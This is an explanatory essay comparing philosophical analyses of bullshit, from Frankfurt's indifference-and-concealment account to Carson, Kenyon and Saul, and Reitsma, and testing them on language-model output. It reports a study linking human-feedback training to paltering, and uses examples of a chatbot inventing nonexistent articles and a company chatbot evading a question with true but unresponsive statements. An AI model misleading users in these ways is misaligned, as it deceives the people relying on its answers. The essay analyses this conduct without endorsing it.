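# Rival philosophical analyses of bullshit and how they fit machine-generated text

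## What the analyses disagree about, and how language models produce text

"Bullshit" is an everyday term of abuse that philosophers also use as a theoretical term. The discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which appeared in 1986 and came out as a small book in 2005. Frankfurt proposed that bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true and hide this from their audience. Later philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this proposal. Some agree that the speaker's state of mind matters but pick out a different state, such as carelessness about evidence or a lack of interest in the question under discussion. Others say the defect is in the text, which is hopelessly obscure or offers much less than it seems to.

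For most of this time, the bullshit under discussion came from people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce fluent text in enormous quantities, and it is disputed whether they have attitudes, meaning mental states directed at something, such as beliefs, concerns and intentions. If bullshit is by definition the work of someone with a particular attitude, a system without attitudes cannot produce any. Yet people readily call some of these models' text bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an experimental study, treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense". Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on bullshit in language models, regards it as highly contentious that such a model can be concerned about things or aware of them.

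Much simpler programs raise the same puzzle. Cova (2024) points out in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* that psychologists who study why people find empty sentences profound have taken their material from random generators, including one called "The New Age Bullshit Generator". Hardly anyone would say such a generator has a mind, so either its sentences are not really bullshit or something without a mind can produce bullshit.

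### Product, activity and agent

It helps to distinguish *bullshit*, the product, from *bullshitting*, the activity, and the *bullshitter*, the agent. Bullshit is a statement or text that has the defect in question. Bullshitting is speaking or writing in the defective way, whatever the result.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, used lying to show that an activity and its usual product can occur separately. A liar who has the facts wrong may say something true by accident, and an honest person may say something false by mistake. Cohen held that at least one kind of bullshit works in the same way. Someone aiming at bullshit may accidentally produce good sense, and a lover of truth may read bullshit in another person's book, believe it and honestly repeat it. Cova describes a pseudo-expert who memorises a few facts that anyone with some training in a field would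 know, and recites them to lay people to pass for an expert. Real experts would probably say that this person is bullshitting, even though the facts are correct and new to the audience.

"Bullshitter" is the most ambiguous of the three words. Cohen gave it two readings: a person who tends to produce bullshit, for whatever reason, or a person who aims to produce it, however often they succeed. "Killer" is similar, since a weed-killer kills weeds without intending to. Wyatt adopts a weaker sense from the philosopher Michael Wreen, in which anyone who produces bullshit on a given occasion is a bullshitter on that occasion, much as anyone who smokes is, in a thin sense, a smoker while smoking. So "ChatGPT is a bullshitter" may mean that the program has produced some bullshit, that it tends to, or that it aims to, and only the last reading involves an intention.

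### Process-based and output-based analyses

Philosophers also disagree about whether to define "bullshit" or "bullshitting" first. Frankfurt starts with the activity and defines bullshit as whatever someone produces by bullshitting. Cohen noticed that this fits only one of two entries in the Oxford English Dictionary, the one for "trivial or insincere talk or writing". The other entry is "nonsense, rubbish", and people can talk nonsense in almost any state of mind, sincere or not.

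Cova calls the two approaches process-based and output-based. A process-based analysis defines bullshit by how it was produced, usually by the producer's attitude. An output-based analysis defines it by features of the text, whoever or whatever produced it. The process need not be mental, which matters for machines. A newspaper that prints readers' letters without checking them has a faulty process, regardless of how its editor feels about truth. A process-based analysis could therefore define bullshit by whether anything in the production of a sentence checked it against the facts, and a program might meet or fail that standard without having any attitudes.

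The analyses disagree about whether bullshit should be identified by the producer's state of mind or by the output. Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, defends the appeal to state of mind by analogy with lies, since a falsehood is a lie only if the speaker intends to deceive. Easwaran argues that "bullshit" is most useful as a term that works like "lie", because English already has "nonsense" for bad text. Cohen's case for the output is partly practical. Critics can see the product but not the process, so they do better to criticize the text than to accuse its possibly innocent author of not caring about truth. This argument needs some adjustment for machines, because parts of the process are on record, including the training targets and the searches that a system ran. However, nobody can tell from the record alone whether any of it amounts to an attitude.

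### What an analysis claims, and why a single case can refute it

PhilPapers' *Conceptual analysis*, a short guide to the method, describes the ideal result as a definition that states necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under the concept, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Being a mammal is necessary for being a whale but not sufficient, since dogs are mammals too. Some conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who are traditionally all and only the people born within the sound of the Bow Bells.

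An analysis has to cover every possible case, so a single counterexample can refute it. The standard example is the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, and the person had good reason to trust the clock, but most philosophers deny that this person knows the time. Such cases, which Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, are evidence that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. Similarly, if someone defined bullshit as false statement, an honest mistake about a train time would show that falsehood is not sufficient, and a boastful but accurate CV would suggest that it is not necessary.

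Counterexamples to analyses of bullshit are rarely that clear-cut, because they depend on whether people agree to call the case bullshit. Cova cites a menu on which fish and potatoes become a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The writer took care that the name fitted the dish. If the name is still bullshit, then bullshit does not require indifference to truth. A defender of Frankfurt can deny that the menu is bullshit, or revise the definition to cover menus.

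A defender can also answer a counterexample without doing either. Cohen drafted a paper full of counterexamples to Frankfurt, then withdrew them as counterexamples because he concluded that he and Frankfurt were describing different things that share a name. Easwaran wants a concept that is useful and extends well to new cases, and does not aim to match ordinary usage exactly, so a mismatch with what people say counts against the analysis without necessarily refuting it. Frankfurt had conceded at the outset that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions for bullshit was "bound to be somewhat arbitrary". According to PhilPapers, almost every element of the traditional method is controversial. Still, a defender faced with a clear counterexample has to say which of these replies they mean, and the replies have different consequences for machines. For example, someone who allows two kinds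 of bullshit can hold that a program produces one kind and is incapable of the other.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

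The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training text of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual token at position $t$, given everything before it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training texts. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9 scores better at that position than one that gave it 0.1. The formula has no term for truth. A common falsehood in the training text shapes the model just as an equally common truth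 would. The model often gives true answers on subjects such as capital cities because much of what people write about them is true.

Developers next train the model on examples of good responses to prompts. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for them and is adjusted to score higher. Without these later stages, it would be fairly easy to describe how such a system relates to truth.

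The score may come from people. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that human preferences between answers are usually used to train a second model, the reward model, which then scores the language model's answers in bulk. This rewards what raters like, and raters can prefer a pleasing answer to an accurate one. *Machine Bullshit* found that training on human feedback was associated with higher scores on the study's measure of indifference to truth, and in particular with more paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

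The score may also come from an automatic check. According to *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), rewards that a program can verify have brought strong gains in reasoning, mainly in mathematics and code, where a final answer is right or wrong and software runs or fails. Researchers have since extended the method to models that use tools. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a very small model to use a search tool by rewarding answers that matched stored correct ones. Its average rate of exact matches rose from about 9% to between 27% and 31% across seven sets of questions, six of which were not used in training. This method rewards correctness directly, but "correct" means matching a stored answer, which can itself be wrong.

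Current systems can also generate intermediate steps before a final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to techniques that let them do so. The model is often only one component of a larger system. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes such a system as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model for another round. The model may only continue text while the system around it looks things up. Applying a process-based analysis therefore requires deciding whether the model's process or the whole system's counts, a problem that seldom arises with human speakers.

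### Five outputs

Five examples of machine text will serve as test cases.

- (A) A user asks for five articles published in the last ten years on deflationary theories of truth, which hold roughly that calling a claim true adds little to making the claim. The chatbot returns a tidy list of five, and none of the articles exists. Wyatt describes this case, with ChatGPT as the chatbot.
- (B) A user asks for the capital of Spain, and the chatbot answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The sentence is an example from *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a paper on whether such outputs are language at all.
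- (C) A furniture company asks for a mission statement and gets: "We bring people together through purposeful design, creating lasting value for every community we touch." It reads smoothly, and it is hard to say what anyone could check. The genre has a place in this literature already: Kotzee, in *Our Vision and our Mission*, borrowed its stock phrases for the title of a paper on Frankfurt.
- (D) A customer asks a phone maker's chatbot whether the battery of the new model lasts longer than that of the old one. The chatbot replies that battery life depends on screen brightness, signal strength and the apps in use, and that all batteries lose capacity with age. Every sentence is true, and the question remains unanswered. The human model is a politician in an example of Thomas Carson's, which Cova quotes. Asked about nominating judges who support abortion rights, she says that many factors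 matter in choosing a judge.
- (E) A user asks when a certain bridge opened. The system searches, finds a local history site with a good reputation, makes sure that the page is about the right bridge, and reports the year it finds there. The site has the year wrong.

A and E are both false but came about in very different ways. B and D are both true, but only B answers the question. C hardly makes a claim that could be true or false. B's description leaves open whether the model produced the sentence from its training alone or after a search, and a process-based analysis may treat the two cases differently.

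### What to ask of each analysis

If an analysis requires the speaker to have attitudes, nobody can apply it to a language model without taking a side on whether the model has any. The exact wording therefore matters a lot. "Does not care about truth" may describe a frame of mind, or merely the absence of one, in which case it is also true of a stone.

The analyses also disagree about whether bullshit requires a speaker. This is a separate question from attitudes, because a text can be a piece of language without being anyone's statement. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that a chatbot's output counts as an English sentence because of the mechanism that selects and produces it, whatever the chatbot's mental states. If that is right, an analysis of bullshit as defective text can be applied to the output directly, but an analysis of it as defective assertion still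 requires someone who asserts. The candidates include the program, the company behind it and the person who passes the text on.

Wyatt treats selectivity as a merit in an analysis, where a selective analysis counts some machine outputs as bullshit and others not. Wyatt compares the invented articles with a referee's report in which Claude identified real flaws in a draft paper. Calling both bullshit seems to miss an obvious difference. But selectivity is not a neutral test, because someone who thinks that bullshit lies in the process, and that the process involved equally little concern for truth in both cases, can call the report both bullshit and useful.

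## Frankfurt: indifference to truth, hidden from the audience

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* first appeared in the literary journal *Raritan*. It later became a book, which has sold more than a million copies, according to Prusak (2025) in *The Ethics of Deception*. Frankfurt works mostly through examples, and they do not all support the same definition, which is partly why philosophers still disagree about what his account is.

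### From humbug to a run-over dog

Frankfurt starts from the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying" of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, especially "by pretentious word or deed". For the sake of argument, Frankfurt treats "humbug" as a politer word for bullshit. He notes that if humbug involves an intention to deceive, then, like a lie, it cannot be identified from the words alone. He thinks pretentiousness often explains why people bullshit but is not part of what bullshit is, so he drops it from the definition.

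On Black's definition, humbug deceives people about the speaker's own mind. Ordinary lies do some of this too. If someone with empty pockets says "I have twenty dollars in my pocket" and is believed, the listener has one false belief about the pocket and another about what the speaker thinks is in it. As Frankfurt reads Black, the main purpose of humbug is to give a false impression of the speaker. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The speech is meant to make the orator look like a patriot with deep feelings about God and country. The orator is not trying to deceive anyone about American history and does not really care what the audience believes about the founders.

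Frankfurt thinks Black's definition fits the orator well but misses what is essential to bullshit. He looks for it in an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and replied that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt suspects Wittgenstein may have been joking, but takes the story at face value to ask what Wittgenstein could have found objectionable in her remark.

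Frankfurt imagines Wittgenstein objecting that Pascal described her feeling far more specifically than she had any basis for, and never considered whether the description was accurate. She was not lying, because she did feel bad and knew that run-over dogs feel bad, and she was not talking nonsense. Her fault is worse than a careless mistake, because people who make careless mistakes are at least trying to get things right, while Pascal "is not even trying". Frankfurt concludes that this "indifference to how things really are" is "of the essence of bullshit".

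Bullshit can be carefully crafted. Frankfurt considers comparing it to shoddy goods, but finds that the comparison only partly fits. Advertising, public relations and politics supply some of the clearest cases of bullshit, and people in those fields use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word right. Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, describes a student who has not studied for an exam and fills pages with half-remembered technical terms. The Fourth of July orator, by contrast, has probably polished and rehearsed the speech. Both are bullshitting, because the orator takes care over the style but not over whether the claims are true. An advertiser could likewise test forty versions of a slogan on consumers without checking whether it is true.

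### The two conditions

For Frankfurt, bullshit requires pretence as well as indifference to truth. He contrasts it with the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound and how others react. Nobody takes the speakers to be committed to what they say. Like bullshit, their statements are only loosely tied to a concern with truth, but Frankfurt says they differ from it because nobody pretends otherwise. Later in the essay, he says that a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, or even about their own beliefs, but "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The audience is supposed to think that the speaker is trying to tell them how things are.

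That gives two conditions, which Briciu (2021) also states side by side:

- The indifference condition: the speaker does not care whether what they say is true.
- The concealment condition: the speaker intentionally hides this indifference from the audience.

Anyone who meets Frankfurt's concealment condition also meets his indifference condition, because nobody can hide an indifference they don't have. But a person can be indifferent to truth without hiding it, as the bull session shows.

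Frankfurt's remarks on Augustine clarify what "not caring" means. For most people, he says, the fact that a statement is false is a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. For the rare person Augustine calls a real liar, who lies for the pleasure of it, falsity is a reason to make the statement. For a bullshitter, it is not a reason either way. Frankfurt allows that the facts may matter to a bullshitter, but only insofar as they affect the chances of getting away with it. A seller who avoids a false claim only because the customer could look it up is still indifferent to truth in this sense.

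Andreas Stokke's summary of the account, which Fisher (2024) reports, has four parts:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what they say is true or false.
2. The bullshitter is indifferent to the audience's beliefs.
3. The bullshitter intends to deceive the audience into thinking that they are not bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

Fisher illustrates this indifference to truth with a politician who says on a visit to a town, "It is the people who make this town the wonderful place it is." The town may owe everything to its natural resources, but the politician neither knows nor cares. Nor does the politician mind whether the audience is convinced, as long as they think the remark is sincere.

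The second part needs a qualification, because the orator cares very much what people believe about him, though not what they believe about the founders. In a 2016 TIME article, *Donald Trump Is BS, Says Expert in BS*, Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter's goal is to "shape the beliefs and attitudes of his listeners". Some of those beliefs may even concern the topic. An advertiser who does not care whether a pill works usually wants customers to believe that it does. Indifference to the audience's beliefs therefore fits the orator and the politician better than it fits advertising, which Frankfurt counts among the classic cases.

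### Lies, and bullshit that is true

The fourth part comes from the contrast with lying. In Frankfurt's description, a liar wants to put a particular falsehood at a particular point in someone's beliefs, so the liar must have a view about what is true and design the lie around it. Someone who lies about being at home on Tuesday evening has to remember where they really were and who might have seen them. Frankfurt contrasts this with advice that a character in an Eric Ambler novel got from his father: "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Someone who follows this advice can make up the surrounding circumstances as well, without any opinion about the facts. Frankfurt therefore places the bullshitter "neither on the side of the true nor on the side of the false".

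Frankfurt later gave up the idea that nobody can lie and bullshit at once. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, quote his concession that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, but that some also happen to know their claims are false, and these "end up not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well". Stokke and Fallis make the same point by adapting his example of a Fourth of July orator. Their orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after research has convinced him that it never happened. He is lying, but he is also bullshitting, because his only aim is to look patriotic and any suitable story would do.

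The concession separates not caring about the truth from not having a belief about it, which are easy to confuse. Kotzee, defending Frankfurt, describes the bullshitter as someone who asserts a claim while believing neither it nor its negation. That fits many cases, but not the advertiser who knows the claim is false. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, finds a contradiction between Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "requires no such conviction" about the truth and his claim that indifference is its essence. Reitsma takes the remark about conviction to make indifference optional. But the two remarks are compatible, because the missing conviction is a belief about what is true, and a person can be equally indifferent to the truth with or without that belief.

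It is harder to tell which ordinary liars are also bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis suggest testing whether a speaker would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not they believed it. If so, the speaker is not guided by the truth. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip, so she tells him it is always raining in Chicago at that time of year, which she believes is false. If she had believed it, she would still have said it to sell the umbrella. Jerry wants to stay home and watch television, so he gets out of a dinner invitation by falsely saying he is dining with his mother. If that had been true, he would presumably have said it because it was true. On this test, Louise is lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis admit that the contrast is open to challenge, because Louise too might have spoken partly to inform Tom if she had believed her forecast.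 The test does at least define "indifference" without referring to the speaker's feelings.

Frankfurt's account also explains how a true statement can be bullshit. Someone who chooses claims for their effect will make some true ones, but not because they are true. Frankfurt says bullshit is phony but need not be false, and compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing. What is wrong with a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how ...". Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, observes that this makes the bullshitter's state of mind sufficient for bullshit as well as necessary, because otherwise a sentence could fail to be bullshit just by being true and sensible. Critics have since looked for bullshitters who deliberately say only true things, and who therefore seem to care about truth.

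### "A greater enemy of the truth"

Frankfurt's best-known claim is that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". He argues that honest people and liars both pay attention to the facts, whether to report them or to misreport them. Bullshitters ignore the facts, and someone who does this often enough may lose the habit of checking them. Bullshitting therefore does more than lying to make a person unfit to tell the truth.

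This argument is narrower than the slogan. It concerns what bullshitting does to the bullshitter, and leaves open whether bullshit harms an audience more than lies do. It is also a prediction about human psychology, for which Frankfurt offers no evidence. Reitsma doubts it. He imagines Edwina, who helps to make a television advertisement for a weight-loss pill and never asks whether the pill is safe. She is indifferent to the truth on that subject, but may care a great deal about it in baseball trivia or constitutional law. Her job also keeps some of her truth-seeking skills in use, because she needs accurate beliefs about what viewers will find plausible. Reitsma grants that some people are indifferent to truth on every subject, but thinks they are much rarer than ordinary bullshitters.

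Kotzee reports another objection, from Jonathan Webber. If bullshit were the greater enemy of truth, one would expect people to blame bullshitters more than liars, but they blame liars more, and Webber thinks they are right to. A liar who is found out loses credibility for both what they say and what they imply, whereas someone who misleads with true statements loses it only for what they imply. This argument works for evasive speakers who keep their literal statements true, but not for the orator, whose literal statements are no more reliable than the implied ones. Frankfurt had himself noticed that people tend to be more tolerant of bullshit than of lies. He left the explanation "as an exercise for the reader", so he evidently did not think that the amount of blame settles which does more damage to truth.

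### How much concealment?

A more basic difficulty is that Frankfurt seems to describe the essence of bullshit twice. In discussing Pascal, he says that indifference to how things are is of the essence. Some pages later, he says that the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic" is misrepresenting what they are up to. Just before the first remark, he says that Pascal's statement is grounded neither in a belief that it is true nor in a belief that it is not. Later writers often quote that sentence as a general definition, and Kotzee applies it to the orator. But the sentence is about Pascal, and the difference matters here because the orator, unlike Pascal, is putting on an act.

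Frankfurt thinks Pascal was very probably making a "somewhat clumsy effort to speak colorfully", and he calls Wittgenstein's reaction absurdly intolerant. She was not trying to pass herself off as an expert on the feelings of dogs, and she had no reason to hide that she was exaggerating. If bullshitting requires trying to deceive the audience about what one is up to, then as far as anyone can tell, she was not bullshitting.

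Other passages also seem to require little or no concealment. Frankfurt says that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about, but a minister who has to answer a question on an unfamiliar subject might openly admit to guessing. Frankfurt also says that people who no longer believe anyone can tell whether statements are true or false, but still make claims about the world, can produce only bullshit. Such people might announce their scepticism in advance.

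Frankfurt's later statements do not settle whether bullshitters must hide their indifference to truth. Mail & Guardian's *Philosopher seeks truth in sequel to On Bullshit* (2006) quotes him calling them "fakers and phonies", which still implies pretence. In *Expert*, an interview for the broadcaster DW, Knigge (2016) asked him for a brief definition, and he answered that the bullshitter does not care about the truth and makes assertions just to manipulate people's opinions or attitudes. Manipulation usually works better when the audience does not notice it, but he did not say that the bullshitter has to hide anything.

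A defender of Frankfurt could weaken the concealment condition to include unintentional misrepresentation. Anyone who makes a statement in ordinary conversation gives the impression of trying to be accurate, and Wittgenstein did take Pascal's remark as a serious description. In that sense, Pascal unintentionally misrepresented what she was doing. But Frankfurt writes of an attempt to deceive, and an attempt must be intentional. Another option is to accept two kinds of bullshit, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater do. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their agenda and "soft" if not.

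On the reading that probably fits the essay best, Pascal's remark only illustrates indifference to truth. Wittgenstein regards it as bullshit, and Frankfurt explains what Wittgenstein thought he had heard without endorsing the verdict. This reading excludes bull sessions, as Frankfurt wanted. However, it requires concealment in every case, so a speaker who is openly indifferent to truth is not bullshitting.

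On this account, a bullshitter must be capable of caring about truth and must present itself as caring. Frankfurt never argues for the first condition, since all his bullshitters are people, but his complaints assume it. Wittgenstein could reproach Pascal for not trying only because she could have tried. The second condition takes more than producing sentences that look like honest reports, because the bullshitter has to intend to give that impression. Reitsma points out that a bullshitter therefore cannot be indifferent to every truth, since deceiving people about what one is doing requires some grasp of what one is doing and of what they will think one is doing.

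## Carson: people who bullshit while saying only true things

In *Lying and Deception* (2010) and a 2016 article, the philosopher Thomas Carson rejects three of Frankfurt's claims about bullshit: that it requires an intention to deceive, that it always falls "short of lying", and that its essence is a lack of concern with the truth of what one says. The third objection is the most serious, because Frankfurt could give up the other two claims and still have a recognisable account.

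### Lying and deceiving

Carson gives an example of bullshit that is also a lie. An administrator at a university that is very intolerant of atheists asks him whether a friend and colleague is an atheist. The friend is one, and would suffer if Carson said so. Carson does not dare to deny it outright, because the administrator would probably find out the truth. So he answers, "as a boy he always went to Church and loved singing Christmas Carols". Carson knows that this is also false, but he does not expect to be caught.

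Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, quotes the case and agrees that the speaker is lying, but denies that he is bullshitting. Briciu says the speaker lies about the friend's childhood and also misleads by implicature, Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without saying it. The carols have no bearing on the question unless they suggest that the friend is a believer. That explains how the answer misleads, but it does not show that the answer isn't bullshit. The speaker has no interest in what his friend did as a boy and would have told the same story, for the same reason, if it had been true. He is therefore indifferent to its truth by the test that Stokke and Fallis apply to Louise and her umbrella. The example matters little, however, because Frankfurt had conceded years before Carson's book that some people lie and bullshit at once.

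It is harder to say whether bullshitting requires an intention to deceive. Carson holds that even lying does not. He imagines a witness to a murder who falsely testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he is afraid that the defendant will kill him. The testimony protects him whether or not anyone believes it, so any deception is an unintended side effect. Carson also says that liars "warrant" their statements, meaning that they guarantee them as true, and that warranting a statement normally invites others to believe it. James Edwin Mahon, reviewing *Lying and Deception*, does not see how the witness can then invite the jury to believe him without intending that they do. One possible answer is that people often issue invitations that they hope others will decline.

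Evasive talk can work the same way. A politician who wants to get past an awkward question succeeds once the conversation moves on, even if every viewer noticed the dodge. She may hope that some of them mistook her reply for an answer, but she doesn't need them to.

### The politician who says nothing false

Such a politician is also Carson's main counterexample to Frankfurt's claim about truth, and the model for the phone maker's chatbot (D). She is asked whether she would nominate people to the US Supreme Court who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. She opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support abortion rights. She replies that many things matter in a nomination, that the Court is a "venerable institution", and that it needs outstanding people. She says she would choose someone with a fine legal mind and enough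 experience, who shares her philosophy of "following the Constitution as it is written". Cova explains that she cares about saying something true because she does not want to be caught saying something false on television.

The argument against Frankfurt can be set out as follows:

1. The politician cares whether what she says is true.
2. She is bullshitting.
3. If lack of concern with the truth of what one says were the essence of bullshitting, nobody with that concern would be bullshitting.
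4. Therefore, lack of concern with the truth of what one says is not the essence of bullshitting.

The conditional premise is hard to reject, because the essence of bullshit must be present in every instance of it. That leaves a defender of Frankfurt to deny either that she is bullshitting or that she cares about truth in the relevant sense.

She also mentions "our blessed democracy" and what the Founding Fathers "wisely intended", which sounds much like Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator. She may care as little as he does whether any of it is accurate. If so, parts of her answer are bullshit by Frankfurt's standard, and those parts may be why people call it bullshit. But the example doesn't depend on the patriotic language. The chatbot's reply about batteries has none, and a customer who wanted to know which phone lasts longer might well call it bullshit.

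### Is the evasive speaker really bullshitting?

According to Cova, the linguist Jörg Meibauer denies that these speakers are bullshitting, because they are not indifferent to truth. This view is consistent, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that bullshit requires indifference to truth, because it assumes that definition.

Briciu offers an independent reason, also from Meibauer. Evasion is a separate kind of misleading speech, in which someone says something irrelevant and thereby conveys that they will not take up what was said before. Grice's example is a person who hears "Mrs. X is an old bag" and responds that the weather has been delightful. The comparison is imperfect because this remark works only if people notice that it is irrelevant, whereas the politician's reply has the form of an answer and works better if they don't. A politician who said "I'm not going to answer that"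 would also be evading the question, but hardly anyone would accuse her of bullshitting. So people object in Carson's case to evasion that passes for an answer, not to evasion alone. Briciu admits that intuitions about such cases differ and that neither side has a conclusive argument.

Easwaran suggests another way to explain away unwelcome verdicts. People may call a statement bullshit because they have good reason to think the speaker did not care about its truth, even when the speaker did. That could explain the reaction of viewers at home, who can only guess at what the politician is thinking, but not the reaction of Carson's readers, who know why the politician chose her words and may still think she is bullshitting.

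Carson argues that his speakers, including the politician, are engaged in bullshitting, the activity Frankfurt wanted to describe. He draws on Cohen's distinction between that activity and bullshit, the product. Cohen pointed out that people can produce bullshit innocently, without bullshitting, so if Carson's examples were only examples of the product, they would not challenge Frankfurt's analysis.

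The politician's case supports his view. She is not an innocent producer, because she pads her reply on purpose. If a school class had asked her what she looks for in a judge, the same reply would have been a little pompous but responsive. So the fault must lie in what she is doing with the words when someone asks about *Roe*.

### Caring about truth only as a means

The better reply for Frankfurt is that the politician doesn't care about truth for its own sake. She avoids false statements because they could lose her votes, and if she were certain that nobody would ever check, she might say anything. Frankfurt had allowed that facts can matter to bullshitters when they affect the chances of getting away with it, so this reply is consistent with his account.

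Cova thinks this makes far too many people bullshitters. A student may answer exam questions correctly while caring only about the grade. A scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than the truth may still examine the evidence scrupulously, knowing that only a true theory will win it. It would be strange to call either of them a bullshitter. Cova adds that nearly all liars would become bullshitters too, since few people lie for the sake of lying. This point is weaker than the two examples, because someone can value truth for its own sake and still put something else first, as an honest person might when lying to a murderer to protect a friend.

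A defender can separate the scientist and the student from the politician by what each must do to succeed. The scientist wins the prize only by giving colleagues a correct theory, and the student gets the grade only by giving the examiner a correct answer. The politician needs only to avoid stating a falsehood, whether or not anyone learns what they asked about. On this reply, she is indifferent to informing her audience and takes care over individual sentences only as a precaution.

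This reply is plausible, but it changes Frankfurt's account. Carson attacked the claim that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth of what they say, whereas the reply makes them indifferent to what their audience learns. Stokke and Fallis make a related change when they define bullshitting by indifference to inquiry, while Briciu focuses on carelessness about evidence. The reply also understates the politician's interest, because she would much rather that supporters of abortion rights did not find out her view.

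Another repair keeps indifference to truth but applies it to what speakers imply. Briciu adapts an example of Grice's in which Ann asks whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so she says that he has been visiting New York a lot. She knows this is true but does not care whether the romance she is hinting at exists. The repair works well here because the bullshit is in what Bea implies. It does not fit the politician, who knows her own position. If she implies that she has an open mind, she implies something she believes is false.

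### Bullshit that fools nobody

Kenyon and Saul support Carson's doubts about deception in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*. They use "bald-faced bullshitters" to mean people who do not intend their audience to believe them and do not try to hide that they are bullshitting. In June 2019, while Boris Johnson was campaigning to become British prime minister, an interviewer asked him what he did in his free time. He said that he turned old wooden wine crates into model buses and painted passengers enjoying themselves on board. According to Kenyon and Saul, nobody seemed to find this believable, and Johnson gave no sign of minding. He must have known whether he had this hobby, so he had a belief about the facts.

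Frankfurt would have to say that Johnson was not bullshitting unless he was trying to deceive someone about what he was up to. Kenyon and Saul reject this condition outright. They also see a tension between Frankfurt's claim that bullshit must be concealed and his claim that there is obviously a great deal of it. That tension is milder than it looks, because people can try to conceal something and fail. The Johnson case is harder for Frankfurt, because Johnson hardly disguised what he was doing, even though he was not in a bull session.

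Kenyon and Saul propose that bullshitters are indifferent to whether their speech gives an audience a basis for believing truths. The audience matters because one utterance may reach several audiences. Donald Trump told the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada, and later said in a speech that he hadn't known whether this was true. Kenyon and Saul doubt that he expected to convince Trudeau, whose advisers would have told him the figures, but think he may have wanted his supporters to believe it. They conclude that he was bullshitting relative to Trudeau and deceiving his supporters.

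Such mixed cases leave Frankfurt a possible defense, since the speaker is still hiding something from somebody. That defense does not work for a case with a single audience, in which a student accused of plagiarism flatly denies it to a dean who, as the student knows, punishes only those who confess. The student does not care what the dean believes. Kenyon and Saul count this and every other bald-faced lie as bullshit. But that verdict follows from their definition, and many people would just call the student a liar, so Johnson's buses are better evidence against the concealment condition.

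Kenyon and Saul only partly agree with Carson. They class carefully phrased truths that are meant to mislead with deceptive lies, as forms of deception, because the speaker cares what the audience comes to believe. On their view, if Carson's politician is trying to keep voters from learning her position, she is engaged in deception and is not bullshitting relative to those voters.

### Bullshitting as insinuation

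Reitsma instead reads Frankfurt as distinguishing liars, who deceive by what they explicitly assert, from bullshitters, who deceive by what they insinuate. He calls his own reading "procrustean" because it leaves out indifference to truth, which Frankfurt regarded as the essence of bullshit.

In Reitsma's example, Edwina makes the advertisement for a weight-loss pill. Her colleagues Ed and Winnie, unlike her, know that nobody has shown the pill to be safe or effective. The advertisement never says that scientists have approved the pill, but it gives that impression. When someone asks Ed directly, he says the pill has met the most rigorous scientific standards, so he is lying as well as bullshitting. Nobody asks Winnie, so she bullshits without lying and can always protest that she never said the pill was safe.

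On this reading, a bullshitter who says only true things is ordinary. Frankfurt wrote that bullshitters may pick out their claims or make them up, and Reitsma notes that someone can pick out claims they believe to be true. Even the Fourth of July orator might idly believe that God had a hand in founding the United States, and use that belief to pass for a patriot. Carson's politician also fits this reading if she means to seem open when she is not.

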